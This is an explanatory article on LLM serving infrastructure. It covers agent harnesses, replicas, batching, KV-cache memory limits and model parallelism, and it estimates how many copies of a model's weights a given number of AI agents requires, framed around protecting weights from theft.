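# Why the number of AI agents running differs from the number of copies of the model's weights

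## What agent instances, replicas and weight copies are

A trained large language model is a very long list of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough of the right hardware can run the model. An AI agent is a program that uses such a model to work through a task. It sends the model some text, carries out the action specified in the reply (such as running a command or searching the web), sends back the result, and repeats this until the task ends. One running task, with its own instructions, history and tools, is an agent instance.

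Thousands of agent instances can use the same set of weights at the same time. The number of AIs running therefore differs, possibly by a lot, from the number of copies of the model that someone could steal. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had about 30,000 agents at work on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Working out the number of weight copies from that figure would require much more information about how the company runs its models.

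The distinction matters most to a developer that keeps its strongest model in-house, uses it for AI research, and wants to stop a foreign state from stealing it. Some of this is already happening. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, presents internal evidence on how much AI systems speed up AI development. By August, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "led" means a person gives a broad instruction and supervises while the AI does most of the task. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than their public ones. An order to such a company to "run fewer copies" would be ambiguous, because the company could halve the number of agents it runs while leaving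 every copy of the weights in place.

### One request, there and back

Following a single request shows where the weights are. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a request to Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI that runs on the user's computer. The user asks it to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file.

The Codex program first assembles a text containing standing instructions, a list of the tools available to the model, a note on which folders the agent may write to and whether it has network access, the current folder, and finally the user's request. It sends this text to OpenAI's servers as an ordinary web request, and a server there converts it into tokens, the integers that stand for pieces of text. None of these steps uses the model's weights.

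Serving systems vary by provider, but the general layout is fairly standard. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a serving system as one or more engines, each holding the model's weights, and a router that picks an engine for each call. The weights must be in the memory of accelerators, chips such as GPUs or Google's TPUs that do the model's arithmetic. A serving machine is a server that holds accelerators for this purpose, often eight of them.

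A large model doesn't fit on one chip. Anthropic, for example, partitions its models across tens of chips or more, according to a footnote in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Each request is therefore answered by a group of chips that together hold one complete, working set of weights. The group is called a replica, and the set of weights is one weight copy, whether it sits in one machine or several. Other names for a replica are common. Wang and colleagues write "engine", and *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) uses "inference worker" for roughly the same thing.

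The replica processes the prompt, then generates the reply and streams it back one token at a time. It stores intermediate results in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. During this time, the agent has an active sequence on the replica. The replica processes the active sequences of many agents together, which is called batching. Batching is the main reason agents can outnumber weight copies by so much. If the replica runs short of cache memory, further calls wait in a queue.

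(Some operators give the reading of the prompt and the writing of the reply to separate workers. A single call then passes through two weight copies in turn, though both of them still serve many agents.)

In Bolin's example, the model's reply includes a request to run a command that prints the README file. The model can't run the command itself, so the Codex program runs it on the user's computer, appends the output to the text, and sends the entire text to OpenAI again. This loop can repeat hundreds of times before a reply contains no tool request. If the history grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues. The weights stay in the provider's accelerators throughout, and only text and some accompanying data cross the network.

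While the command runs, the agent has no active sequence. *Astraea* (2025), a paper on scheduling model calls for agents, reports waits from under a millisecond for some software calls to several minutes when a human has to respond. At any moment, some agents are active, some have calls in the queue, and others are waiting for a tool or a person. A developer can therefore add agents without adding replicas, if it accepts longer queues once the replicas are full.

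If the operator keeps an agent's cache in place during a tool call, the replica avoids processing the same text twice, but the cache takes up accelerator memory while the agent waits. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* notes that operators can move such caches to ordinary memory or to disk. Either way, the waiting agent takes up cache space but doesn't add another copy of the weights.

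The number of active sequences per agent also varies. Wang and colleagues contrast mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent that alternates between model calls and tool calls, with Open Deep Research, which may send many calls in parallel to summarise what its tools have found. A task that makes parallel calls can have a dozen active sequences for a few seconds and then none. Even a simple alternating agent is hard to predict. When Wang and colleagues ran mini-SWE-agent twice on identical requests with the same random seed, using OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the number of model calls per request differed between the runs by 12.9 on average, about three quarters of the mean number of calls. Any conversion from agents to active sequences therefore has to be an average, and the actual number can vary considerably around it.

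### An agent is a record and a program

Codex sends the whole conversation history with every request, even though OpenAI's interface offers a way to refer back to an earlier response. Bolin says this keeps each request "stateless", meaning the provider doesn't have to store the conversation, which helps customers who have opted out of data retention. As a side effect, each request contains everything the model needs for its next step, so any replica with the same weights can process it.

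*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the bare model a "stateless text-completion engine" and the software that supplies its memory, tools and goal a "harness". Without the harness and the history, only the weights remain on the replica, and they are the same weights every other agent is using.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a commercial service built on this separation. The service has a session, which is a log of events that is only ever added to; a harness, which is the loop that calls Claude and passes on its tool requests; and a sandbox, where Claude's code runs. In an earlier design, all three shared one container (an isolated environment for running software), so the session was lost if the container failed. The log is now stored outside the container. When a harness crashes, a new one starts, fetches the log and resumes the same agent's work from the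 last recorded event.

Anthropic writes, "Scaling to many brains just meant starting many stateless harnesses". This is easy to misread because Anthropic uses "brain" to mean Claude together with its harness, and only the harness, which is ordinary code, multiplies. A thousand such "brains" could all be calling one replica.

The harness can run far from the weights. Wang and colleagues note that the logic of agent applications runs mainly on CPUs, the general-purpose processors in any computer, and sends its model calls to a separate serving system. Codex CLI, for example, runs on a laptop. Under Anthropic's earlier design, some customers could run the harness in their own environment so that Claude could work on resources in their private clouds. Someone who breaks into such a machine may get the agent's history, and perhaps credentials for calling the model, but the machine holds no weights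 to copy. However, serving machines also have CPUs, so a developer could choose to run agent programs right next to the weights.

An agent also doesn't have to stay with one replica. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* describes a trade-off between two ways of routing calls. Routing by load avoids queues but may send one agent's successive calls to several workers, each of which has to process the history from scratch. Routing calls to workers that already have the history cached saves that work but risks overloading the workers with the most useful caches.

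Anthropic's 2025 postmortem shows this in a real service. From 5 August of that year, some requests to its Claude Sonnet 4 model went by mistake to servers set up for much longer texts. The fault affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Anthropic's routing is "sticky", so follow-ups to a misrouted request were likely to go to the same server. Sticky routing is only a preference, used to save computation. An agent whose requests go to a different server loses some time but keeps its history.

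The harness and the serving system are separate, so neither shows what is happening in the other. *Can Agent Harnesses and Inference Engines Hear Each Other?* (2026) observes that harnesses determine which agents run and when their calls are ready, but have no direct access to the queues, batches and caches on the serving side. The serving system receives standard model calls, with the agent-specific parts already handled elsewhere. Anyone who wants both numbers will probably have to count agents from the harness records and replicas from the serving records.

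Robotics has a small-scale version of this arrangement. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RoboScope Kit*, test robot-control models in simulation. Each simulator is a program that repeatedly queries a model for the robot's next action, much as a harness does. The existing test software paired one simulator with one loaded model, and on one benchmark the GPU averaged only 14.3% utilisation. Wu and colleagues split the two into separate pools, so that, for instance, eight simulators share two replicas. Their tuning software keeps doubling the number of simulators as long as each doubling raises throughput by at least 25%, and only then tries adding replicas. They write that "GPU memory holds *g* copies of the model however many simulators run", where *g* is the number of replicas. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures*, use a similar layout,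 with many simulators and a single shared service for each large model. Each robot model in Wu and colleagues' tests fits on one GPU, which a frontier language model does not, but the counting works the same way.

### From agents to sites

It takes several steps to get from the number of agents to the number of places that hold weights, and each step has its own ratio. For example, suppose a developer has 1,000 agents, all on the same model, and a fifth of them are active at once, which makes 200 active sequences. If one replica can handle 50 sequences at a time, the developer needs four replicas. If each replica is split across two serving machines, there are eight machines, none of which holds a complete copy. All eight might be at one site, or the developer might divide them between two. A site is a building or other physical facility where weights are stored or used.

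| Link | What sets the ratio | Section that works it out |
|---|---|---|
| Agents to active sequences | How much of the time agents spend waiting | How many replicas a number of agents needs |
| Active sequences to replicas | How many sequences one replica can batch | How many replicas a number of agents needs |
| Replicas to machines | The size of the model and how the operator splits it | How many machines each replica occupies |
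| Machines to sites | Where the developer puts its machines | How many sites and stored copies there are |
| Stored copies (outside the chain) | How the developer saves, backs up and distributes weights | How many sites and stored copies there are |

The chain applies to one model at a time. A company whose agents use three different models has three chains, and a headline number of agents may cover all of them. The same model can also run in different places. In 2025 Anthropic offered its publicly sold Claude models through its own interface, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI, on three families of chips. A developer could keep an internal model in far fewer places.

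The last row of the table is the one that a count of agents misses altogether. A replica has to get its weights from somewhere: in Wu and colleagues' software, for example, each replica begins by reading a checkpoint, which is a saved file of the model's weights. A developer will normally have such a file in storage before the first agent starts, and may well have backups and copies at other sites for faster loading. These serve no agent. They are complete all the same, and a thief could run the model from any of them. So the total is

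weight copies = replicas + stored copies.

If the developer in the example has one master file and two backups in addition to its four replicas, it has seven weight copies for its 1,000 agents. If it doubles the number of agents without adding replicas, it still has seven copies, but the agents wait longer for replies. If it stops every agent and shuts down the replicas, it has three copies left.

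## How many replicas a number of agents needs

Researchers have published measurements of the first two ratios in the chain, which are the share of agents active at once and the number of sequences one replica can batch. Most cover coding agents and open-weight models, and the figures vary widely.

### Why one replica can serve many agents

Engineers call reading the prompt "prefill" and writing the reply "decoding". As imec's *What is your GPU* explains, decoding several sequences together produces one new token per sequence at each step. Each sequence keeps its own cache. The number of sequences decoded together is the batch size, written B in the formulas below.

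In every step, the accelerators must read weights from memory before computing with them, and the reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that decoding involves little computation for each byte read, so memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, becomes the bottleneck. Once a chip has read a block of weights for one sequence, it can apply the same block to many others in little extra time.

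*Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026), a blog post that uses DeepSeek-V3 as its example, gives a lower bound on the time for one step:

time per step ≥ (weights + B × text length × cache per token) / memory bandwidth

The weights appear only once, however large B is. Schreiber, writing for the AI company Aleph Alpha, describes them as a fixed amount of data that the whole batch shares, while the caches add a variable amount.

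DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 GB at 8 bits each. Suppose a replica has eight accelerators that can each read 4.8 TB a second, as Nvidia's H200 can. Reading all the weights takes 17.5 ms. The cache for a 5,000-token text is about 0.35 GB, which adds less than a hundredth of a millisecond. A step therefore takes at least 18.4 ms with 100 sequences and 19.3 ms with 200, so the replica produces twice as much text in 5% more time.

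(The formula overstates the cost of very small batches for this model. DeepSeek-V3 consists largely of sub-networks called experts, and each token uses only 37 billion of the 671 billion parameters. Different tokens use different experts, though, so a batch of many dozens of sequences needs most of the weights in every step.)

Measurements show the same pattern. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro*, from August 2026, reports tests of a newer 1.6-trillion-parameter model on two machines with eight Nvidia H20 accelerators each. With 8,000-token inputs, and without guessing several tokens ahead, the peak time per token was 26.4 ms for one sequence and 31.7 ms for sixteen. Sixteen agents could therefore share the replica, with each token taking only 20% longer than if one agent had the replica to itself.

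In early serving systems, all the sequences in a batch had to start and finish together. If three replies needed 50 tokens each and a fourth needed 1,000, three of the batch's four places were empty for 950 steps. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) credits a system called Orca with the solution, which was to reschedule the batch at every step so that waiting sequences immediately take the places of finished ones. This method, called continuous batching, is now standard.

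A later system, vLLM, saves memory by storing each cache in small pages that can sit anywhere in memory, so a replica doesn't have to set aside one long block for a reply of unknown length. Sequences that begin with the same text can also share pages.

Continuous batching suits agents because their calls are short. In the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, the median call produced 214 tokens, and the median stretch of generation lasted 5.7 seconds. An agent's sequence stays in the batch for a few seconds, and then another agent's sequence replaces it while the first agent runs a command.

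### What share of agents is active

If N is the number of agents and f is the average fraction of time that each spends waiting on the model, then

active sequences = N × f

This assumes each agent makes one call at a time. The best public data on f probably come from Zhu and colleagues, who logged 43 developers' everyday use of Claude Code and Codex between September 2025 and June 2026, about 4,300 sessions. Between a user's request and the agent's final answer, model generation took 41% of the time and tools took 60% (the two can overlap a little). An average step had 11.5 seconds of generation and 16.8 seconds of tool use.

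Over whole sessions, f was 3.3%, because people left sessions open for hours or days. Capping each pause at one hour raises it to 14.5%. So the right value depends on what the developer counts as a running agent. For agents that work through tasks without waiting for a person, 41% is the most relevant of the three.

*Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher values. They ran Claude Code with two open-weight models of about 30 billion parameters on five sets of benchmark tasks, and the model accounted for 71–98% of the running time. Tools took a larger share of the time on GAIA, whose general-assistant tasks involve a lot of web searching, than on the other four sets.

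The gap is less surprising than it looks, because f depends on the speed of the model and of the tools:

f = model time / (model time + tool time)

With the averages from Zhu and colleagues, f is 11.5 / 28.3, or 41%. If the same model ran at half the speed, f would be 23 / 39.8, or 58%, and the same agents would have 40% more active sequences. Slower tools lower f. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask the Tool, Don't Guess*, replayed commands from public coding-agent runs on an idle machine, and the commands finished about ten times faster than in the original runs. When other busy workloads shared the machine, most calls took several times longer. Running more agents on the same tool machines may therefore lower f.

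A few long calls take up most of the tool time, so a typical call is a poor guide to f. In the *TraceLab* data, calls of more than a minute were only 4% of the total but made up 85% of all tool time. The median call took 0.3 seconds, and an estimate based on it would put the share of time agents spend on the model too high, at about 95%. In another set of runs, Liu and colleagues found that under 3% of calls took up almost two thirds of the tool time. These long calls are mostly software installations, builds and test suites. To estimate f, a developer needs to average over enough work to include many of them.

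An agent can also hand part of its task to a subagent and wait for the result. Yuan and colleagues count this wait as tool time, and on GAIA such a call took between 5 and 15 minutes on average, depending on the model. But the subagent makes its own model calls during that time, so it should count as a separate agent, or f will be too low.

N × f is also only an average. If 1,000 agents work independently and f is 0.41, an average of 410 sequences are active, with a standard deviation of √(N × f × (1 − f)), or about 16. The number would rarely go above 460. For ten agents the average is 4.1 and the standard deviation is 1.6, so a small group needs proportionally more spare capacity. If a developer starts a thousand agents at the same moment, their activity is not independent, and the number of active sequences can vary more than this, at least for a while.

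### The replica formula

If one replica can handle B sequences at once, the number of replicas is

R = N × f / B, rounded up

With 1,000 agents, f = 0.41 and B = 50, this gives 8.2, so the developer needs nine replicas. With eight, calls would pile up in the queue.

B has two upper limits, one from memory and one from speed, and the lower of the two applies.

### How many sequences fit in memory

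The weights and the caches share the accelerators' memory. Whatever the weights leave free is available for caches, so

B ≤ (usable memory − weights) / (cache per token × text length), rounded down

DeepSeek-V3's cache takes 70.272 KB per token when each number is stored in 16 bits, according to Zhao and colleagues. Eight accelerators with 141 GB each have 1,128 GB in total. Some of this is needed for working space, so suppose that 90%, or 1,015 GB, is usable for weights and caches. This is close to the 91% that LMSYS set for a machine with the same amount of memory. The weights take 671 GB, which leaves 344 GB for caches.

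| Text length | Cache per sequence | Sequences that fit (B) | Replicas for 410 active sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 tokens | 0.35 GB | 979 | 1 |
| 100,000 tokens | 7.03 GB | 48 | 9 |

The longer text is more realistic for a coding agent. An agent with 5,000 tokens of text has barely started its task, and the median call in the *TraceLab* data reused about 119,000 tokens of earlier history.

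The size of the cache matters as much as the size of the model. Zhao and colleagues list 516 KB per token for Llama 3.1 405B, more than seven times the figure for DeepSeek-V3. Stored at 8 bits on the same machine, the Llama model would leave 610 GB free, far more than DeepSeek-V3 does, but that space would hold only 11 sequences of 100,000 tokens. An estimate of B for a closed model based on its parameter count alone could therefore be wrong by a large factor.

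The figures of 979 and 48 hold only if the replica stores each sequence's cache once. DeepSeek-V3 keeps its cache small by compressing the data for all its attention heads (the parts of the model that process information from earlier text) into one short vector per token. If an operator divides the heads among eight accelerators, each accelerator needs that same vector, so the replica stores eight copies of every cache. Each accelerator has 43 GB free, so B falls to 122 for short texts and 6 for long ones. At 100,000 tokens each, the 410 active sequences would then need 69 replicas instead of nine.

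Operators can avoid the duplication by giving each accelerator its own sequences and splitting only the experts across accelerators. LMSYS uses this layout when it wants high throughput. Every accelerator then needs a copy of the attention weights, which uses some of the memory saved.

Shared text, by contrast, raises B. If all the agents begin with the same 20,000 tokens of instructions and the replica stores that part once, each 100,000-token sequence needs its own cache for only the remaining 80,000 tokens, and B rises from 48 to 60.

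Larger replicas also hold more sequences per accelerator. DeepSeek-V3's weights take 671 GB whether they are spread over eight accelerators or sixteen, so going from eight to sixteen increases the space for caches from 344 to 1,359 GB and raises B at 100,000 tokens from 48 to 193. Two separate eight-accelerator replicas would hold 96 sequences in total, so the developer can serve twice as many long sequences on the same hardware with one copy of the weights as with two.

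In LMSYS's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 256,000-token sequences, a replica of 16 accelerators could take 8 sequences per accelerator, or 128 in total, and a replica of 32 could take 16 per accelerator, or 512 in total. The true maximums may be somewhat higher, because LMSYS only tested batch sizes that doubled at each step. The smaller replica was up to 20% faster per accelerator at some batch sizes, since less of its traffic crossed between machines.

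Software can also change B a lot. LMSYS increased the token capacity of one two-machine setup from 1.1 million to 11 million tokens per accelerator by storing the expert weights in fewer bits and keeping less auxiliary data with the cache. The setup could then handle 4 sequences of a million tokens, 8 of 512,000 or 16 of 256,000, so the number of sequences was inversely proportional to their length, as the formula predicts.

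### What happens to the cache while an agent waits

B so far covers only active sequences, but the caches of waiting agents need space too. *CacheWise* (2026), a study of how to serve coding agents, notes that the combined caches of all sessions are likely to exceed accelerator memory.

If the operator keeps every agent's cache in accelerator memory even while the agent waits, f doesn't affect the memory calculation. All 1,000 agents need space, so at 100,000 tokens the operator needs 1,000 / 48, which rounds up to 21 replicas. If the operator moves each waiting cache out and brings it back before the agent needs it again, nine replicas are enough. Real systems probably need between nine and 21.

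Zhu and colleagues use their logs, which include pauses by users, to estimate the cost of different policies. The table applies their ratios to the replica with room for 48 long caches.

| How long the operator keeps an idle cache | Idle cache per unit of active cache | Calls that find their cache intact, by share of input tokens | Active sequences out of 48 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.74 | 85.4% | 27 |
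| 5 minutes | about 1.9 | about 94% | 16 |
| 1 hour | 5.07 | 98.6% | 7 |

The logs don't cover the internal workings of Anthropic's or OpenAI's systems, but they do record how many input tokens came from a cache. Cache misses began to appear after gaps of about five minutes between calls to the model, and after an hour almost every call missed the cache. The overall hit rate was 95.7%, because most tool calls finish in well under five minutes.

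Ideally, an operator would keep the cache during a short tool call and move it during a long one, but it has to decide before it knows how long the call will take. According to Liu and colleagues, existing systems use a fixed time limit, the time elapsed so far, the tool's history, or an estimate that the agent program declares in advance. They instead track the tool's progress while it runs. In one example, a 232-second software build had to compile 66 files, so the number finished gave a good idea of the time remaining. With these progress reports, the wait for the first token after a tool result was about 21% shorter for the slowest tenth of model calls than under the usual policy of discarding the least recently used cache.

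Running more agents than a server's memory can hold can reduce the total work it does. Yuan and colleagues increased the number of agents on a server with two Nvidia H100 accelerators and the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B. With up to 15 agents on a set of command-line tasks, 99% of the earlier text was still in the cache at the next call, and each call generated 30 tokens a second. With 20 agents, the share still in the cache fell to 17% and the speed to 17 tokens a second, because agents kept displacing each other's caches and the server had to process the same histories again. With 25 agents, the speed fell to 10 tokens a second. If all the agents were generating at once, total output would have fallen from about 450 tokens a second with 15 agents to 340 with 20 and 260 with 25.

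### How batch size slows each agent

A replica may have room for more sequences than the developer wants to run on it, because each extra sequence slows the others. For the DeepSeek-V3 replica above, reading the weights alone takes 17.5 ms, which allows 57 tokens a second per agent. If caches fill the rest of the memory, each step has to read all 1,015 GB, which takes 26.4 ms and allows 38 tokens a second per agent.

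Real slowdowns are larger because each step also includes arithmetic and traffic between accelerators, both of which grow with the batch. Zhao and colleagues calculate the traffic for an idealised case in which each accelerator holds one expert and processes about 32 tokens at a time. Every token travels to nine experts and back in each of 61 layers. Over a 400-gigabit network this takes 14.76 ms per step, which limits speed to 67 tokens a second. The transfer time is proportional to the number of tokens, so with 64 per accelerator the limit would be about 34. On a rack where 72 GPUs share much faster links, the limit for 32 tokens would be around 1,200 a second, though Zhao and colleagues stress that nobody has tested this figure.

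The LMSYS tests show the whole trade-off. The replica in the table runs DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 32 H20 accelerators, each with 141 GB of memory, in four machines. It uses 4-bit expert weights and drafts several tokens ahead, then checks them together.

| Sequences on the replica | Tokens per second for each, 4,000-token input | 64,000-token input | 256,000-token input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 75 | 72 | 70 |
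| 128 | 59 | 55 | 52 |
| 256 | 52 | 48 | 43 |
| 512 | 35 | 32 | 29 |
| 1,024 | 22 | 19 | does not fit |

Going from 32 to 1,024 sequences at the shortest length makes each one 3.4 times slower, but the replica produces over nine times as much text in total. The developer has to choose a point on this scale, and its choice determines the number of weight copies. Take the 410 active sequences again, with 64,000-token inputs. If each agent must get at least 70 tokens a second, the developer needs 13 replicas. At 50 tokens a second it needs four, and at 30 it needs one. (Slower generation would also raise f, so the real difference would be somewhat smaller.)

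A company that wants research results quickly might well pay for the 13 copies of the weights. But if someone ordered it to hold fewer copies, it could still run all 1,000 agents, only more slowly.

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI systems, directly measures how many agents a system can serve. Its *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays recorded coding sessions and adds agents until the system misses a speed target. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, three quarters of requests must reach the target speed, set at 20, 60 or 180 tokens a second, and the test also limits the wait for the first token. According to the company's *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, inputs range from about 5,000 to 131,000 tokens, with a mean of 27,000. The simulated agents also pause for tools, so the result already accounts for f.

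*AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (2026), a secondary account on a personal blog, gives results for the 20-token target. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, supported 57.5 agents per GPU, or about 4,100 per rack. The older H200 supported 1.4 agents per GPU, or about 11 per eight-GPU machine. At these rates, 1,000 agents would fit on one GB300 rack or need about 90 H200 machines.

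The H200 result seems inconsistent with the LMSYS table, where a chip with the same amount of memory handled 32 sequences at about the same speed. Different test conditions probably explain much of the gap. Artificial Analysis measured the complete service, including prefill, while LMSYS measured only decoding, on a replica of 32 accelerators. Artificial Analysis also set up the H200 without the vendor's help, and warns that better settings might improve the result considerably. The tool pauses in its test last five seconds at most, with a median of about one, so its agents keep the model busier than those of Zhu and colleagues did. A value of B from one of these tests therefore can't be used for a different setup without adjustment.

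Prefill can need replicas of its own. LMSYS read prompts on separate machines, and each pair of these holds another complete set of weights. An operator with this layout has to add

prefill replicas = new input tokens per second / tokens per second that one prefill replica can read, rounded up

At 28.3 seconds per step, 1,000 agents make about 35 calls a second. In the *TraceLab* logs, a call that follows a tool result has on average about 3,600 tokens that aren't in the cache, so the system would have to process nearly 130,000 tokens a second. Each LMSYS pair peaked at 16,900 tokens a second, so the developer would need eight pairs. About two thirds of those tokens are old text that the system has to process again, and without this repeated work three pairs would be enough. This estimate applies one model's workload to another model's speed, so it is only good to an order of magnitude, but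 prefill could evidently account for more copies of the weights than decoding does.

All these numbers also go out of date quickly. In *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) tracked DeepSeek-V4-Pro on several types of hardware after its release in April 2026. On Nvidia's B200, at 50 tokens a second per user, better software alone raised output per megawatt from 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens a second by 5 June. On AMD's MI355X, which had barely worked at first, throughput rose more than a hundredfold in about a month. A developer with a fixed number of agents could have shut down some of its B200 replicas in June and still served every agent at the same speed.

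## How many machines each replica occupies

The number of machines each replica occupies depends on the size of the weights, the memory of each machine and how the operator splits the weights. Many operators spread each replica over far more machines than the minimum, which tends to reduce the number of copies of the weights they need.

### The minimum number of machines

A replica has to hold all the weights, so

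machines per replica ≥ weights / usable memory per machine, rounded up

A machine with eight 80 GB accelerators has 640 GB of memory, which is too little for DeepSeek-V3's 671 GB. The machine in the earlier examples, with eight 141 GB accelerators, has 1,128 GB, which is more than enough. Deployment guides for DeepSeek-R1, a model of the same size and design, are consistent with this. *深度解析:通过 AIBrix 多节点部署 DeepSeek-R1 671B 模型*, from the Chinese cloud provider Volcengine, specifies sixteen 80 GB accelerators, while vLLM's *DeepSeek R1* specifies eight H200s, which have 141 GB each.

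The table applies the formula to several models, again assuming that 90% of the memory is usable. The last model is hypothetical, because developers of closed frontier models mostly don't publish their sizes.

| Weights | Machines with eight 80 GB accelerators | Machines with eight 141 GB accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 at 4 bits, 336 GB | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 at 8 bits, 671 GB | 2 | 1 |
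| DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 4 bits, 800 GB | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 8 bits, 1,600 GB | 3 | 2 |
| Hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters at 8 bits, 5,000 GB | 9 | 5 |

In practice, an operator often rounds up further to a number that divides the model evenly, such as four machines instead of three.

How many machines a replica needs depends more on the total memory of each machine's accelerators than on their number. According to vLLM's *DeepSeek V3.1*, one Huawei machine with sixteen 64 GB accelerators can hold an 8-bit version of that model. The 4-bit version of DeepSeek-R1 needs only four of Nvidia's B200 accelerators, so a machine with eight can hold two copies.

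A replica at the minimum size may have little memory left for caches. LMSYS fitted DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a single machine with eight 141 GB accelerators, but the machine could handle only one sequence of a million tokens at a time.

An operator can go below the minimum number of accelerators by moving some of the weights to the server's ordinary memory, which is larger but much slower. CNews' *Nodul запустила DeepSeek V4.1 Flash на 2 видеокартах вместо 8* (2026) reports that the company Nodul ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on two H200s instead of the usual eight. Each H200 had about 139 GB free, but its share of the weights would have taken about 147 GB. Nodul therefore kept the most frequently used experts on the accelerators and the rest in ordinary memory, so only the machine as a whole held a complete copy. By Nodul's own measurements, choosing the experts from a record of real coding work and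 making some other changes raised the median speed with 20 simultaneous sessions from 5.4 to 36.4 tokens a second for each agent.

Some models have parts that are well suited to ordinary memory. LMSYS (2026) moved a set of lookup tables there in tests of the same model on four GB300 accelerators. This left room for 36% more cache, and the model generated text at about the same speed.

### Tensor parallelism

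Tensor parallelism cuts the large matrices inside each layer into slices. If eight accelerators share a model this way, each holds roughly an eighth of every layer. All eight work on the same token at the same time, and they have to combine their partial results before any of them can continue. This normally happens twice per layer, so a model with 61 layers needs over 120 exchanges for each step of generation.

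The main advantage of splitting each layer across eight accelerators is speed for a single sequence, since they can read their slices of the layer simultaneously. In LMSYS's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a single machine processing one sequence at a time generated 183 to 271 tokens a second, depending on input length. A layout that split the layers between two machines generated 150 to 174.

The exchanges require fast links. In the LMSYS machines, each accelerator has a 900 GB/s connection to the others in the same machine. Links between machines are much slower. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026), which analyses a DeepSeek model on two machines, gives about 100 GB/s in each direction for a whole machine of eight accelerators. Operators therefore usually keep tensor parallelism within one machine, but they can extend it to two. The baseline for the tests in LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with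 PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) uses sixteen-way tensor parallelism across pairs of machines.

Very thin slices are also inefficient. Current GPUs work best with multiples of 128. One dimension of DeepSeek-V3's matrices is 18,432, and splitting it across 32 accelerators gives slices of 576, which isn't a multiple of 128.

### Pipeline parallelism

Pipeline parallelism splits the model between layers. With two machines, the first might hold layers 1 to 30 of DeepSeek-V3 and the second layers 31 to 61. The first machine runs each token through its layers and sends the intermediate result to the second. This result is a list of 7,168 numbers, or about 14 KB at 16 bits each, which the network between the machines can easily handle.

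The drawback is that the machines work in turn. This doesn't speed up the processing of a single token, which still has to go through every layer, and each machine sits idle between turns unless it has other work. With a long prompt, an operator can provide that work by dividing the prompt into chunks, so that the first machine starts on the next chunk while the second processes the previous one.

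LMSYS compared two-machine and four-machine pipelines for reading prompts. The wait for the first token was 19.5% shorter on two machines when prompts had 32,000 tokens, but 45% shorter on four when they had a million. LMSYS uses both setups, so the number of machines per replica varies within one service.

Operators often combine the two methods. LMSYS's low-latency layout for generating text splits the layers between two machines and uses tensor parallelism across the eight accelerators in each. It generates a single sequence more slowly than the single machine does, but it has much more room for caches.

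### Expert parallelism

According to *Think Before You Grid-Search*, models in the DeepSeek-V3 family have 58 layers with 256 "routed" experts each, and each token uses eight of the 256 in each layer. Each of these layers also has a "shared" expert that processes every token. A routed expert has about 44 million parameters, so the routed experts together take up about 654 GB of the 671 GB.

Expert parallelism gives each accelerator a few complete experts from each layer. The accelerator that handles a sequence sends each token to the accelerators that hold its chosen experts, then collects the results. These transfers can limit generation speed, as the earlier figures for DeepSeek-V3 showed.

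Operators choose this method for high throughput. A larger group leaves more room for caches and sends each expert tokens from many more sequences at once. In LMSYS's 2025 tests, a group of nine machines produced 5.2 times as much text per machine as the baseline pairs, largely because each accelerator could handle four times as many sequences. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) cites measurements by the AI company Perplexity in which output per machine also rose with group size. The gains don't continue indefinitely. In LMSYS's 2026 results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, described above, two-machine groups were slightly ahead of four-machine groups at some batch sizes.

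Another weakness of expert parallelism is that some experts are much busier than others, and all the accelerators have to wait for the slowest one in every layer. According to vLLM's account of large-scale serving, even an accelerator with no sequences of its own has to run empty passes to stay in step with the group. Because of this uneven load, LMSYS decided against expert parallelism for reading prompts on its H20 machines. It used tensor parallelism for the experts instead, which meant sending more data but gave every accelerator the same amount of work.

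### Which weights a replica holds more than once

With expert parallelism, each accelerator usually has its own copy of the attention weights. In the 2025 LMSYS layout, each accelerator also has its own copy of the layers without experts and of the final layer that chooses the next token, and only the routed experts are divided among the accelerators.

Operators also duplicate the busiest experts. DeepSeek's load-balancing software, for example, can add 32 such copies to the 256 experts in each layer. In the LMSYS tests, such balancing raised throughput by 49% for reading prompts and by 154% for generating text.

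The table gives estimates of how much this adds for DeepSeek-V3 at 8 bits. The estimates assume that every accelerator holds all the weights outside the routed experts (about 17 GB) and that the two larger groups have 32 extra places per layer.

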